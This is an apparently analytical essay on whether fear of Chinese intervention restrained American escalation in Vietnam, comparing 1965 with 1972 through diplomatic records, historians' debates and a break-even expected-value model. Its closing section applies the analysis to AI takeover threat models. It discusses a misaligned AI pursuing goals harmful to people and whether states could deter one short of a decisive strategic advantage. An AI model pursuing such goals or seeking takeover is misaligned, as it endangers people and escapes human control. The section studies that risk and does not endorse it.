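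American policy adjusted to all this only gradually. In June 1969 Nixon relaxed economic controls on dealings with China, which the Office of the Historian treats as one of his first signals to Beijing. In 1970 he sent American troops into Cambodia, and in February 1971 South Vietnamese forces invaded Laos to cut the Ho Chi Minh Trail. Johnson had refused to let Westmoreland attack the enemy in either country. China's response was mild. It let its new contacts with Washington lapse for a while, and a week after the attack in Laos it promised Hanoi another 400 million yuan in aid. In 1970 it also offered volunteers for building projects in North Vietnam, but Hanoi declined. Neither operation tested China's restraint much, because Cambodia does not border China and the fighting in Laos was far from the Chinese frontier.

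### What Kissinger and Zhou told each other

Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, flew secretly to Beijing on 9 July 1971. Pakistan had passed messages between the two sides and provided the aircraft. Zhou had once asked Pakistan's president to carry a warning to Johnson.

According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kissinger told Zhou that the United States would set a date for withdrawing all its forces from Indochina in return for a ceasefire and the release of American prisoners. He said the United States would not help overthrow Nguyen Van Thieu, South Vietnam's president, but would not return if the Vietnamese overthrew him after American forces had left. If the talks with Hanoi failed, the war would continue, but Kissinger promised that the United States would never direct its military action against China.

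Johnson's government had given China similar assurances, but Mao had kept moving factories into the mountains. Kissinger's assurances were easier to believe because Nixon had already brought home more than 300,000 troops, which made it unlikely that the United States was preparing to invade China through Vietnam.

Zhou asked that all foreign troops leave and that the peoples of Indochina settle their own affairs. He said China had "not sent one single soldier to fight" in Vietnam, only engineers with anti-aircraft guns to protect them, and he called this entirely different from what it had done in Korea. He understated the role of the gunners, who had spent years firing at American aircraft. Zhou was now playing down troops that China had wanted Washington to notice in 1965.

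*My Talks with Chou En-lai* (Kissinger, 1971) reported to Nixon that Zhou had warned about escalation but had "made clear that China would not intervene". Kissinger had good reason to present his trip as a success, so his summary alone would be weak evidence, but Zhou repeated the point more precisely the following year, and China acted accordingly. Zhou also said he had not known about Kissinger's recent secret meetings with the North Vietnamese in Paris. If that was true, Hanoi was no longer telling China what it was offering the United States.

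At this stage Kissinger linked Vietnam to the new relationship with China. Two-thirds of the American forces on Taiwan were there to support operations elsewhere in Asia, and he offered to remove them soon after the war in Indochina ended. Zhou cared more about Taiwan than about any other issue, so the offer gave China a reason to want the war to end and a further reason not to join it.

The separation came later, as each side found that it could keep talking while the fighting continued. Kissinger returned in October 1971 for twenty-five hours of meetings with Zhou, according to the National Security Archive. In November, Pham Van Dong went to Beijing to ask the Chinese to withdraw their invitation to Nixon. They refused, but they had already promised Hanoi 1.8 billion yuan for 1972, partly to show that they were not abandoning it. Nixon visited China in February 1972. Vo Nguyen Giap, the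 North Vietnamese defence minister, told the Soviet leaders that China's strategy was to compromise with the United States. When Kosygin asked at whose expense, Giap implied that it was Vietnam's.

Nixon's visit did not lead China to press Hanoi to make peace, and he told his advisers that May that he "didn't get a damn thing on Vietnam". But it did give his government a chance to prepare Beijing for possible American escalation. By Kissinger's count, the government warned the Chinese half a dozen times after the visit that it would react strongly if Hanoi tried to win the war by force.

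### The decision to mine Haiphong

Hanoi tried to do so on 30 March 1972. In what Americans called the Easter Offensive, it sent some 125,000 regular troops and more than 200 Soviet-made tanks into South Vietnam. Nixon resumed heavy bombing of the North, at first mostly below the 20th parallel. *Summit in the Balance* records that he announced on 26 April that American troops would keep leaving and that the air and naval attacks would continue as long as the offensive did. On the same day, one of Kissinger's deputies briefed China's ambassador to the United Nations, Huang Hua, on Kissinger's recent talks in Moscow, including their discussion of Vietnam. The meeting appears in the Office of the Historian's *Documents on China, 1969–1972*.

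On 6 May Kissinger asked his staff what would happen if the United States mined North Vietnam's ports and bombed its railways. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record* summarises their answers. John Holdridge, the China specialist, thought Beijing might send some manpower, let North Vietnamese aircraft shelter at Chinese airfields and open its southern ports to Hanoi's supplies. He expected relations with China to cool but did not foresee a major confrontation. He said Washington understood the Chinese better than in earlier years, when there had been "great concern" that their forces would intervene.

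In 1965 American officials had seen North Vietnamese fighter planes retreating to Chinese bases as a likely first step towards war with China. Holdridge listed the same move as one of several inconveniences. Helmut Sonnenfeldt, the Soviet specialist, thought Moscow would probably cancel Nixon's summit there later in May 1972, but he did not expect a war either.

Winston Lord was the only person in the room who opposed the operation. He doubted that it would work. In a separate memorandum, he warned of a confrontation with the Soviet Union like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, except that the United States no longer had nuclear superiority and would have public opinion against it. He also feared that relations with China would cool, perhaps with a serious break or some reconciliation between Beijing and Moscow, but he did not predict that China would fight.

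Nixon met the National Security Council on the morning of 8 May. The White House's *National Security Council Meeting* (1972) records more than three hours of argument in which nobody mentions Chinese intervention, though the minutes omit a paper that Helms, by then director of the CIA, read out. Most of the discussion was about whether the plan would work, much as it had been at the Senate hearings of 1967. Nixon asked why cutting off supplies should succeed when it had failed from 1965 to 1968. Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, answered that North Vietnam had then brought in so much by sea that its railways ran at only 10 to 15 per cent of capacity. With the ports closed, it would have to run many more trains, some in daylight, when pilots could hit them. North Vietnam's army also had far more vehicles and guns than in 1968, and used up fuel and shells much faster.

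Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, objected that the battle in the South would be decided on the ground and that mining would have no effect there for four to six months. William Rogers, the secretary of state, gathered from Helms's paper that most of the supplies could come by rail. Kissinger replied that North Vietnam imported only 300,000 tons by rail and would have to find another route for 2.2 million tons that came by sea.

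Nixon thought there was a better than even chance of failure if he did nothing more and a better than even chance of success if he acted. Kissinger also put the chance that Moscow would cancel the summit at better than even. In the break-even arithmetic, an equally high risk of war with China would have outweighed almost anything the United States could hope to gain in Vietnam. A cancelled summit was a much smaller loss, so Nixon could accept that risk. The change between 1965 and 1972 was therefore as much in C, the harm from the reaction officials feared, as in p, its probability.

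Nixon ordered the mining that afternoon. The mines were set to activate after 72 hours, which gave foreign ships time to leave and reduced the danger of sinking a Soviet one. The bombing spread across the North, including the three rail lines from Hanoi to the Chinese border, and Nixon insisted that there be no more starting and stopping.

### How Moscow and Beijing responded

The Soviet Union protested but did not cancel the summit. Nixon had also considered cancelling it if the military position did not improve. The Nixon Foundation's *Keeping Moscow Off Balance* (2018) quotes the Soviet leader, Brezhnev, telling Kissinger that cancelling would be "quite a big gift to the Chinese". Kissinger's crisis committee decided not to answer the Soviet protest for the time being and to say only that summit preparations were continuing, according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Washington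 Special Actions Group Meeting*. Nixon went to Moscow in May as planned.

In 1965 McNamara had worried that the rivalry between China and the Soviet Union might draw Chinese volunteers into North Vietnam. In 1972 the rivalry helped Washington, because each country stood to lose if it broke with the United States and the other did not.

China's first complaint in May was that American aircraft attacking North Vietnamese barges had damaged some Chinese merchant vessels. Beijing published the protest on 9 May, and Washington quickly expressed regret and offered to discuss compensation. In *My May 16 Meeting with the Chinese*, Kissinger describes Huang Hua as solemn but restrained on Indochina and says he seemed "to go through the motions".

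China had stopped threatening to fight for North Vietnam, but it was spending more than ever to help it keep fighting. By Shao and Zhang's figures, Chinese aid in 1972 came to more than 2.2 billion yuan, four times the total for 1970. China sent mine-sweepers to Haiphong, although its leaders thought Hanoi should have asked the better-equipped Soviets. It also laid an emergency pipeline from the border that carried 41.2 million gallons of petrol and diesel between the end of May 1972 and February 1973, or roughly 14,000 tons a month and 120,000 tons in all. Moorer had told Nixon that North Vietnam's stock of 100,000 tons might last three months, and Laird thought four, so the pipeline could have met around half of the country's normal needs.

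Kissinger returned to Beijing from 19 to 23 June 1972, while American aircraft were bombing near the Chinese border. Kissinger (1972), in *My Trip to Peking, June 19-21*, told Nixon that the reception had been the warmest yet. When he asked whether Zhou's talk of China "gritting its teeth" meant direct military support for Hanoi, Zhou said that he meant only getting supplies through and that China would not intervene unless directly attacked. Zhou rather mildly asked for an end to the bombing and mining and advised the Americans not to corner the North Vietnamese. He said that China and the United States must try to relax tensions even if the war went on.

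Zhou became heated only about violations of Chinese territory. He produced charts, photographs and bomb canisters to prove that American aircraft had crossed the border several times and dropped two bombs inside China on 10 June. Kissinger disputed some of the incidents but said the Americans had widened the buffer zone for their aircraft, and Zhou confirmed that none had crossed since the new rules took effect on 12 June. Both governments still took violations of Chinese airspace seriously, and the border strip, which Johnson had begun to open to bombing in 1967, was one of the few places where Nixon became more careful during the campaign.

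The White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1972) records that in their last session Zhou said China could neither impose terms on the Vietnamese nor "fight on their behalf", citing the joint communiqué that China and the United States had issued during Nixon's visit. He said that he himself would have accepted the American plan for a ceasefire and withdrawal that left politics to the Vietnamese, but that Hanoi could not rely on it.

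Zhou contrasted this with Korea, where China had said it would not stand by and Truman had not believed it. Kissinger asked whether China would have intervened if the Americans had stopped at the narrow part of the peninsula. Zhou replied that China would have stayed out if the Americans had fought only slightly north of the 38th parallel, but that once they took Pyongyang they could not have stopped. He also said that Mao had moved his forces into place before the warning but had not yet finally decided to send them into Korea. This was a softer threshold than the one Zhou had given Panikkar in 1950, and he was speaking to a guest he wanted to convince that China was reasonable. Still, his view that a successful army cannot easily stop resembles the American analysts' fear that a small landing in North Vietnam might end in the collapse of its government.

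The two men also talked at length about the Soviet Union. Kissinger said that the United States could not rule out using nuclear weapons first, and hinted that it might do so if China were attacked. He was suggesting, very vaguely, that the United States might extend its deterrence to China, whose nuclear programme American officials had discussed destroying eight years earlier, in 1964.

Hanoi and Washington reached a basic agreement in October 1972, but the final talks broke down, and on 18 December Nixon sent B-52s and other aircraft against Hanoi in the most concentrated bombing of the war. China, which had promised North Vietnam another 1.35 billion yuan and $100 million in cash three weeks earlier, did not enter the war. Shao and Zhang say the bombing played a major part in bringing Hanoi back to the talks, though the agreement of 27 January 1973 differed little from the October one.

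### 1965 and 1972 compared

In 1965 Johnson would not let American pilots bomb Hanoi, Haiphong or the railways near China. In 1972 Nixon attacked all of these within weeks and mined the ports. American officials had feared Chinese intervention in 1965 but hardly mentioned it in 1972, which suggests that the fear had restrained Johnson.

The timing fits this conclusion badly. By early 1968 William Bundy already expected neither Beijing nor Moscow to react unacceptably to mining or all-out bombing, yet a month later Johnson began to reduce the bombing, and at the end of October he stopped it. China then withdrew its troops, clashed with the Soviet Union and invited Nixon to Beijing, but for more than three years the United States carried out only limited raids and left most of North Vietnam alone. If fear of China had been the main limit, Nixon would have had no reason to wait until 1972. The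 lower risk from China allowed him to escalate, but he did so only when North Vietnam's attack made it seem worthwhile.

Bombing the North and closing its ports seemed worth ordering in 1972 partly because of the kind of army Hanoi had sent south. In 1965 communist forces in the South needed few supplies from outside, and bombing could not stop those few. The divisions of 1972 had tanks, trucks and heavy guns, so closing the ports and railways could be expected to hurt them. The value of bombing (G in the arithmetic) had therefore risen as the danger of Chinese intervention fell, and either change alone might have tipped the decision.

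Nixon also had fewer alternatives. With only about 69,000 Americans left in South Vietnam and more going home, he could not reinforce the ground war as Johnson had done, and he worried that the remaining troops would be trapped if the South collapsed. Johnson's domestic concerns had mostly favoured acting quietly, but Nixon had political reasons both for and against escalation. John Connally, his treasury secretary, told him that failure would mean defeat at the next election, while Laird thought a wider air war would put him on the defensive in the campaign.

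American aims had also shrunk. Washington was asking for a ceasefire, the return of its prisoners and a chance to leave, terms that Zhou himself called reasonable. These smaller aims were one reason China was less likely to intervene, since they gave it less cause to see the bombing as the start of an attack on North Vietnam's existence. The two explanations are therefore hard to separate, even in principle.

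Nixon's 1972 mining of North Vietnam's harbors is weaker evidence about China than the bombing of the border railways, because the ban on mining had always had more to do with Soviet ships. Nixon lifted it when he could offer Moscow a summit and use its rivalry with China as leverage. But Johnson had begun bombing the railways in 1967, years before Kissinger's trips to Beijing. Washington had learned some of what it knew in 1972 about China's tolerance for bombing from Rolling Thunder.

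The ban on invading North Vietnam held throughout. When Rogers asked on 8 May 1972 whether anything would work better than mining, Moorer said only an amphibious landing would. Nixon said he had a Marine division in Okinawa but had promised not to send ground troops, and the meeting moved on. If China had been the only obstacle, invasion should have become a serious proposal again as the danger of Chinese intervention receded. But by then the American public's impatience and the shrinking army were sufficient obstacles.

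The reasons that later kept the ban in place may not have been enough in 1965, when the army was growing and Johnson had more public support. No one found out whether China would still have fought for Hanoi's survival. When Zhou promised that China would stay out unless attacked, the Americans were fighting an air war and he knew they were leaving.

Johnson's officials had looked for ways to show Hanoi that no invasion was coming. Nixon instead told the National Security Council never to say what the United States would not do, and he wanted to leave "the threat of marines hanging over them". Hanoi seems not to have worried much, since it had sent fourteen divisions into the offensive, which it could hardly have risked if it expected marines to land behind them.

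## Was the fear justified? The debate since 1975

Allen Whiting, who had analysed intelligence on China at the State Department while Johnson was escalating the war, published *The Chinese Calculus of Deterrence* in 1975. The book is still a starting point for this debate. Whiting argued that Beijing had backed its warnings with visible preparations, and that these had helped keep American troops out of North Vietnam. Others have since called the same warnings a bluff. Because no American army crossed the 17th parallel, both sides of the debate have had to infer how Mao would have responded from his statements, military preparations and support for North Vietnam.

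Much of Whiting's evidence concerned those preparations. Walton quotes his description of the Chinese base at Yen Bai, which grew to nearly two hundred buildings and a large runway. If the Americans had taken Hanoi and Haiphong, North Vietnam's leaders could have fought on from this base on their own soil, a refuge the North Korean government lacked after it fled Pyongyang in 1950. China also built airfields just north of the border, concentrated its few MiG-19 fighters in the area and held joint air exercises with the North Vietnamese. All this would have helped China fight for Hanoi, but the airfields and fighters would have been equally useful for defending southern China.

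Harry Summers, an Army colonel, criticized American caution in *On Strategy* (1982). He argued that the United States had saved South Korea even after China entered the war, so American leaders should have learned that they could fight and win a limited war in Asia despite Chinese intervention. Instead, they resolved never to fight another land war there, and their fear became "a kind of self-imposed deterrent". Summers thought China had bluffed the United States through most of the Vietnam War. He did not call the fear foolish, and he admitted that nobody knew whether China had ever intended to intervene. But he argued that the worry had stopped American planners from thinking, so they left the enemy's territory safe while their ally's was open to attack.

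Summers had little evidence of what Mao intended. He pointed out that Mao had refused in 1965 to join the Soviet Union in helping Hanoi, and had told Edgar Snow he suspected Moscow of trying to draw China into a war with the United States. In *The Chinese Threat in the Vietnam War* (1992), the political scientist John Garver pointed instead to the enormous sums China had spent moving industry inland. He argued that China did this because its leaders expected to lose the coastal factories early in a war with the United States. Garver agreed with Summers that fear of China had helped Hanoi win by leading Washington to escalate gradually, but he thought the danger was real.

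### What the Chinese sources added

In 1995 two Chinese American historians, Chen Jian and Qiang Zhai, published accounts based on Chinese military histories, memoirs and collections of leaders' papers. One of the most useful books, a 1989 history of the PLA by Li Ke and Hao Shengzhang, went out of circulation soon after publication because its authors had allegedly released secrets without permission.

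The new sources showed that China had sent far more men than Washington realised. Whiting had put the total at about 50,000, but the Chinese figure was 320,000. The 1967 peak was nearly four times the CIA's highest estimate from 1966. More than 150,000 men served in anti-aircraft units alone, according to Chen's figures, cited by Walton. An American army marching on Hanoi in 1967 would therefore have met several times as many Chinese soldiers as its planners expected. Chinese official numbers should be treated with some caution. Walton notes that China claims to have shot down 1,707 American aircraft, but he gives the American total for the entire war as 1,096.

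Zhai replied to Summers in the bulletin of the Cold War International History Project. He argued that Mao's suspicion of Moscow did not make him less serious about Vietnam. Mao was competing with the Soviets to lead the world's revolutionary movements, and he wanted to prove that his militant policy worked better than their coexistence with the West. He used the American threat to mobilise Chinese society for his domestic campaigns, but he also genuinely feared that the United States would attack China. If Washington had done what Summers recommended, Zhai concluded, there would have been "a real danger of a Sino-American war".

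These are good reasons for Mao to have helped Hanoi, but they do not show that he would have fought an American army for it. He could compete with Moscow and rally the Chinese public by sending rifles and anti-aircraft gunners. His decision to withhold pilots in 1965 suggests that he judged each kind of help by how likely it was to bring on a war. Shao and Zhang similarly think that Chinese aid in general followed Beijing's strategic interests more than Hanoi's needs. But they also suggest that Mao might have had to fight, because he had promised so often not to ignore an attack on North Vietnam that by the spring of 1965 he felt he could no longer avoid confronting the Americans there.

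Some Chinese officials had wanted to avoid such promises. In February 1962 Wang Jiaxiang, who ran the party's relations with foreign communists, urged China's leaders to limit their support for revolutions abroad. The economy was in ruins, and he warned against another Korean-style war in Vietnam and against letting Khrushchev drag China into one. Mao rejected the advice as appeasement. That summer China agreed to give Hanoi enough rifles and guns for 230 infantry battalions. Zhai believes that this decision helped bring the Americans into the war by helping the guerrillas in the South.

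The Chinese sources also undermined some confident readings of Beijing's public statements. In September 1965 Lin Biao, the defence minister, put his name to a long article, *Long Live the Victory of People's War!*, which Johnson's officials took as a warning not to invade North Vietnam. The article told revolutionaries to rely on themselves, and Kissinger later thought the officials had missed this hint that China would stay out. Other scholars compared it with an article by Luo Ruiqing, the chief of staff, and concluded that the two men were quarrelling over how to respond to the Americans. Zhai found nothing in the Chinese material to confirm this. A single writing group under Luo had drafted both articles, and when Luo asked Lin for instructions, Lin gave none.

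### Moving the factories inland

The Third Front programme impressed Garver. China's arms industry was especially exposed because fourteen large cities held nearly three-quarters of its aircraft industry and more than three-quarters of its warship industry. In two speeches in August 1964, Mao told the party leadership to split factories in two and move one part inland, and to move universities and scientific academies there too. He wanted new railways built through the mountainous southwest as fast as possible, and said workers could tear up other lines if they ran short of rails.

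The programme's cost gives some idea of how afraid Mao was. Zhai reports that the government set aside three billion yuan for the provinces' own small arms factories, less than 5 per cent of the budget for the national programme. The whole programme must therefore have cost more than 60 billion yuan, whereas the large aid agreement China signed with Hanoi in July 1965 was worth one billion. Walton adds that building in such rugged country made every project more expensive and slowed China's industrialisation. Beijing still kept the programme going until 1971.

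The scale of spending on the Third Front is strong evidence that Mao thought an American attack possible, but weaker evidence that he would have fought for North Vietnam. The plan was to survive the loss of the coast and then wear down an invader in the interior. Given that plan, Mao might have preferred to lose Hanoi rather than give the Americans a reason to bomb Shanghai. The programme also reflected worries beyond Vietnam. Lin Biao first used the term "Third Front" publicly in 1962, in a speech about a possible landing by Chiang Kai-shek's forces from Taiwan.

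Mao's fear could still have brought him into the war if he had seen an American invasion of North Vietnam as the first stage of an attack on China. Walton calls that belief mistaken but not irrational. He cites a 1966 CIA estimate that Mao and his circle expected the Americans to join Chiang in overthrowing them once enough troops were on the border. The American political scientist Hans Morgenthau saw a similar danger on the American side. He warned in July 1965 that a government that blamed Hanoi for the Viet Cong's victories might eventually blame Beijing for Hanoi's victories.

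The Cultural Revolution, which Mao began in 1966, is the best evidence that he did not expect war soon. Walton doubts that Mao would have thrown his government into chaos if he thought an American attack was imminent. Garver had suggested that Mao might have seen the purge as preparation for war, much as Stalin thought that destroying his opponents made the Soviet Union readier to fight. The comparison explains how Mao could have purged his party while fearing war, but Stalin was also counting on some years before war came.

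### Could the Chinese army have changed the outcome?

Walton also argues that even if Mao had been ready to fight, China most likely could not have prevented an American success in Vietnam. The PLA was in poor condition in the mid-1960s. Few of its conscripts had seen combat, soldiers had gone hungry in the famine, and many were disaffected. Peng Dehuai, who had commanded the Chinese armies in Korea, lost his post as defence minister in 1959, and his successor, Lin Biao, put political instruction ahead of professional training. Over the following years the party dismissed nearly all of the army's most senior professional officers. Luo Ruiqing, who had negotiated the promises of June 1965 with Hanoi, was removed that December. China had beaten India in a short border war in 1962, but Walton thinks that victory only gave Lin false confidence.

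China would also have had trouble getting an army to the battlefield and supplying it there. The thirteen divisions in the Joint Chiefs' estimate of March 1964 would have come without their heavy artillery and tanks, and China could have supplied fewer of them during the rainy season. American aircraft would probably have won control of the air quickly and attacked the few roads south, so most Chinese units would have moved at walking pace, while American helicopters could carry whole units over the same ground. To hold Hanoi or Haiphong, the Chinese would have had to mass their troops where American guns and bombers could reach them. They would also have lacked the surprise that had helped them so much in 1950, unless American commanders ignored what they had learned in Korea.

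Admiral Elmo Zumwalt told Walton in an interview that the armed services had thought they could take Hanoi and Haiphong, stop there, and beat the Chinese if they intervened. Walton also cites a March 1966 poll in which 73 per cent of Americans wanted to keep fighting even if China sent a great many troops, and only 8 per cent wanted to withdraw.

The Korean War casts doubt on some of this confidence. MacArthur had also expected American aircraft to slaughter a poorly equipped Chinese army. Surprise explains why he was wrong in November 1950, but not how the Chinese held a line across the peninsula until July 1953 under constant air attack. Public support for a war also tends to fall once the fighting is under way, as it did during the Korean War.

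Walton is probably right that China could not have driven the Americans out of Vietnam, but it could still have made an invasion of the North not worth undertaking. He accepts that the communists could have withdrawn to the far north of the country, or into China, and raided from there while they prepared a larger offensive. The United States would then have had to garrison North Vietnam for as long as China chose to keep fighting, or attack the bases across the border. Summers had described the same dilemma in Korea, where the Americans could not defeat the Chinese armies without carrying the war into China and risking war with the Soviet Union as well.

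### When the risk was highest

Walton's forecasts of Chinese behaviour are more cautious than his conclusion that Washington was deceived about the danger. He thinks China would have tried to fight at almost any time if the Americans had clearly set out to destroy the North Vietnamese state. It would also probably have fought in 1965 if they had occupied the Red River delta around Hanoi and left only the far north to the communists. By 1967, with the Cultural Revolution under way and the Soviet Union a growing worry, Mao might have looked for a quick settlement after such an attack instead. A landing a few miles north of the demilitarized zone, with clearly stated limits, might not have provoked him even in 1965. That is close to the distinction between the upper and lower parts of North Vietnam that Chinese planners drew, according to Villard (2022), in *Were We Right to Be Afraid of China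 During the Vietnam War?*

Walton and Zhai largely agree about how China would have responded to a march on Hanoi in 1965. Mark Moyar took a different view of the timing in *Triumph Forsaken* (2006), a revisionist history of the war up to the summer of 1965. He argued that Johnson could have sent troops into North Vietnam or Laos in 1964 or early 1965 without much danger of a Chinese response, but lost this chance by holding back.

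Shao and Zhang quote several remarks by Mao that support Moyar. On 13 August 1964, soon after the Tonkin Gulf raids, Mao complained to Le Duan, the head of the North Vietnamese party, that the PLA's General Staff was too eager to send troops. He asked how Chinese soldiers would operate in Vietnam and cope with the language. When he got no clear answers, he decided to keep them on China's side of the border for the time being. In October he told the North Vietnamese prime minister that China's air force and navy would only train at home. In January 1965 he admitted to Snow that his earlier statements about sending troops had been "empty talk".

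However, Mao was speaking when no American army was about to invade. In June 1964 he had promised Hanoi that Chinese forces would cross the border as volunteers if the United States attacked the North. A month later he told another Vietnamese delegation that such an attack would no longer be Vietnam's affair alone. After the Tonkin Gulf raids he sent more troops to the four southern provinces nearest Vietnam, because he thought China had put too few on the border at the start of the Korean War. By the spring of 1965 he had changed his mind again and believed that war was inevitable and better fought sooner than later.

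Another objection to Moyar's argument is practical. The United States began 1965 with some 23,000 military advisers in South Vietnam and would have needed months to assemble an army that could invade the North. Beijing would have seen the buildup, and Mao was preparing his country for war within about three months of talking to Snow.

### Did American leaders want to be deterred?

Walton finds it astonishing that such cautious warnings worked so well. In theory, a threat should fail if the target doubts that the other side will act on it or does not expect to suffer much if it does. He thinks China's threats were weak on both counts, so he looks for the explanation in Washington. Because of the Korean War, officials there took any Chinese threat seriously, and they thought China too radical to predict. Johnson and many of his advisers also exaggerated its strength, and Johnson once spoke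 of "two hundred million Chinese coming down those trails". Finally, Walton argues that these men in a sense "wanted" to be deterred, because they did not know how they wanted to fight the war and the danger from China gave them a respectable reason to reject options they already disliked.

This could mean that Johnson saw little to gain from a wider war, so even a modest risk was enough to stop him. That would be ordinary deterrence, with no self-deception. Johnson's domestic programme, his doubts about bombing and his wish to keep the war short and cheap, which Wawro emphasises, would all have made escalation less valuable to him. It could also mean that he and his advisers exaggerated the danger because it suited them. Walton clearly means something like this too, since he says they discounted evidence of Chinese weakness and ignored the Joint Chiefs' view that China could do little in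 Vietnam.

Some evidence supports the harsher reading. Officials seldom asked what an invasion would require, as they might have if China had been the only thing holding them back. They also kept most of North Vietnam off limits to bombing for more than three years after the danger from China began to fade.

But Johnson was listening to his analysts on invasion. In 1966 they still expected an invasion to bring China in, although they knew of China's internal troubles. The Joint Chiefs' more optimistic estimate of March 1964 was about bombing and similar measures, so it gave Johnson little reason to think an invasion safe. He also raised the danger in private with his generals in July 1965, and approved the troop increase anyway. Restraint was politically difficult for him too. Wawro quotes Ronald Reagan's demand for full mobilisation and a blockade of Haiphong, and describes Johnson's dread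 of running for re-election against such critics while Saigon fell. Restraint also left Johnson fighting a war he could neither win quickly nor abandon, which counts against the view that he was using China as an excuse.

### The dispute in numbers

People who agree about China's intentions can still disagree about what Johnson should have done, because they may differ on how much harm a war with China would have caused. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an escalation is worth 10 to the United States if China stays out. If a war with China would reduce that value by 100, escalating is worthwhile only when the probability of war is below 10 per cent. If the war would reduce it by only 25, the threshold rises to 40 per cent.

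Suppose everyone agrees that the chance of Chinese intervention is 20 per cent. An adviser who puts the cost of the resulting war at 100 expects the United States to lose 10 on average, since 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −10. An adviser who puts it at 25 expects a gain of 5, since 10 − 0.2 × 25 = 5. Studying Mao's papers would not settle their disagreement, because they disagree about C, the cost of the war, rather than p, the probability that China would intervene. Zhai, who writes of "dire consequences for the world", resembles the first adviser, and Walton, who thinks the PLA would have been no match for the Americans, resembles the second.

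But a small loss from Chinese intervention would not by itself justify a march on Hanoi. If China had a 75 per cent chance of entering the war, the expected loss would be 18.75 even on the colleague's figures, well above the gain of 10. Walton's conclusion therefore also depends on a large gain, G. He believes that an invasion offered the best chance of a quick and favourable end to the war. If such an end were worth 40, the gain would exceed the expected loss by 21.25.

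In his 2024 history of the war, Wawro gives reasons for a low value of G. He agrees with the revisionists that restraint made Washington look weak, and writes that graduated pressure only convinced Hanoi, Beijing and Moscow that the Americans were not serious. But he thinks South Vietnam was too corrupt and divided for any military success to produce a lasting peace. If a lasting victory were worth 40 but an invasion had only a one-in-four chance of producing it, G would be back at 10.

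The calculations so far assume, in line with Walton's claim that China could not have changed the outcome, that the United States keeps its gain even if China intervenes but has to fight a larger war. In Korea, the United States lost the gain as well, because Truman gave up trying to unify the country after the Chinese attacked. If the same happened in Vietnam, an escalation would be worth (1 − p) × G − p × C on average, and the break-even probability would be G/(G + C) instead of G/C.

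| Gain from escalating | Cost of war with China | Break-even probability if the gain survives Chinese entry | Break-even probability if Chinese entry also destroys the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10% | 9% |
| 10 | 25 | 40% | 29% |
| 40 | 100 | 40% | 29% |
| 40 | 25 | Above 100% (no risk is too high) | 62% |

On these numbers, whether China could have spoiled an American victory matters a good deal to someone who, like Walton, expects small losses from the war and a large gain from winning it. If China could not spoil the victory, that person should escalate even if China is certain to fight. The question hardly matters to someone who expects a ruinous war for a small gain.

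The cost, C, is especially hard to estimate because it includes the small chance of a nuclear war. Walton thinks China would not have used its few nuclear weapons in Vietnam, since the United States could have retaliated with far more. But the greater danger may have come from the American side, because after Korea many American planners did not want to fight China on land again without nuclear weapons. Someone who thinks a president would have refused to use them can put C fairly low, even if China's army was stronger than Walton believes, but anyone who thinks he might have agreed must put it very high, however weak that army was.

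### What the records cannot settle

The National Interest's *America's Last 'Pivot' to Asia* (2015) summarises an article on the crisis of 1964–65 from that June's issue of a Chinese journal of Communist Party history. The article divides the crisis into three phases. In the first, China and the United States both took a hard line after the Tonkin Gulf incident. In the second, Beijing tried to calm things down in the autumn of 1964, and American intelligence took this for weakness. In the third, the United States escalated in 1965 and Chinese leaders became "strong and unyielding". In the author's view, China won the contest by deterring a ground war in North Vietnam and China.

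The argument that firmness works had an obvious use in 2015, when China and the United States were again in dispute over the South China Sea. Lyle Goldstein of the US Naval War College, who wrote the summary, found the thesis somewhat disturbing for that reason. The author also counts preventing an American invasion of China as a success, although Washington had no wish to invade. But the sequence fits Mao's changes of mind as Shao and Zhang describe them. It is also a problem for Moyar's argument, because the mild Chinese statements of late 1964 may have encouraged the American escalation that made Mao more willing to fight.

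Historians may not learn much more for some time. Shao and Zhang write that the Chinese authorities tightened access to the archives again in the early 2000s, and that interest in China's part in the war then dwindled. Party and state offices selected and published much of the material that scholars can read. Mao made many of his best-known remarks to foreigners whom he wanted to encourage, restrain or impress. He had reasons both to tell the North Vietnamese in June 1964 that his soldiers would come and to tell an American journalist seven months later that this had been only talk.

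Full access to the Chinese archives might show how many divisions the General Staff had ready in 1965 and what orders they had. It would probably not show what Mao would have done if American troops had crossed the 17th parallel, because he may not have known himself. By Zhou's account, Mao was still undecided about Korea in October 1950, when his armies were already at the border.

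## Would anything restrain a hostile AI in the same way?

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) defines a misaligned AI system as one that pursues goals humans do not desire. Such a system could harm people without hating them. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if an AI does not care about people and uses the world's resources for its own ends, people tend to die as a side effect. A "hostile" AI in this sense is one that stands to gain from something that harms people.

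How far anyone could restrain a hostile AI depends on the size of its lead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead so large that no other actor or group of actors could stop its holder. The United States was much stronger than China in 1965 but had no such advantage over it.

### What held the United States back

China could not have defeated the United States, and Walton doubts that it could even have saved Hanoi. But it could have turned an invasion of North Vietnam into a long land war, which Johnson badly wanted to avoid. A third party can therefore restrain a stronger side without being its equal, as long as it can inflict harm that the stronger side wants to avoid.

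China also had its own reasons to fight for North Vietnam, including the shared border and its rivalry with Moscow. Its record in Korea made its warnings believable. Johnson had other things to lose, above all his domestic programme. He did not think a Chinese attack was inevitable, so he could avoid the danger by keeping American troops south of the 17th parallel.

Several of these conditions concern the stronger side. If Johnson had not cared about casualties, money or re-election, he would have had much less to fear from a Chinese army. An AI might not care about these things, so whether it can be restrained depends on what it stands to lose as well as what others can do to it.

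### Nuclear-armed states as the third party

An AI without a decisive advantage would still depend on data centres, power stations and chip factories, which governments could destroy. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* points out that several militaries can each start a very destructive war. If a takeover by an AI seemed imminent, one of them might strike first. Foresight warns that the expectation of a takeover could therefore cause a catastrophe even if the AI never acted. But an AI that expected to lose its hardware in such a war would have a reason to hold back.

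These states would have more at stake than China did in North Vietnam. If the AI threatened one country, the others could expect to be next. If it threatened everyone, each state would be threatening to fight in its own defense, which is the easiest kind of threat to believe.

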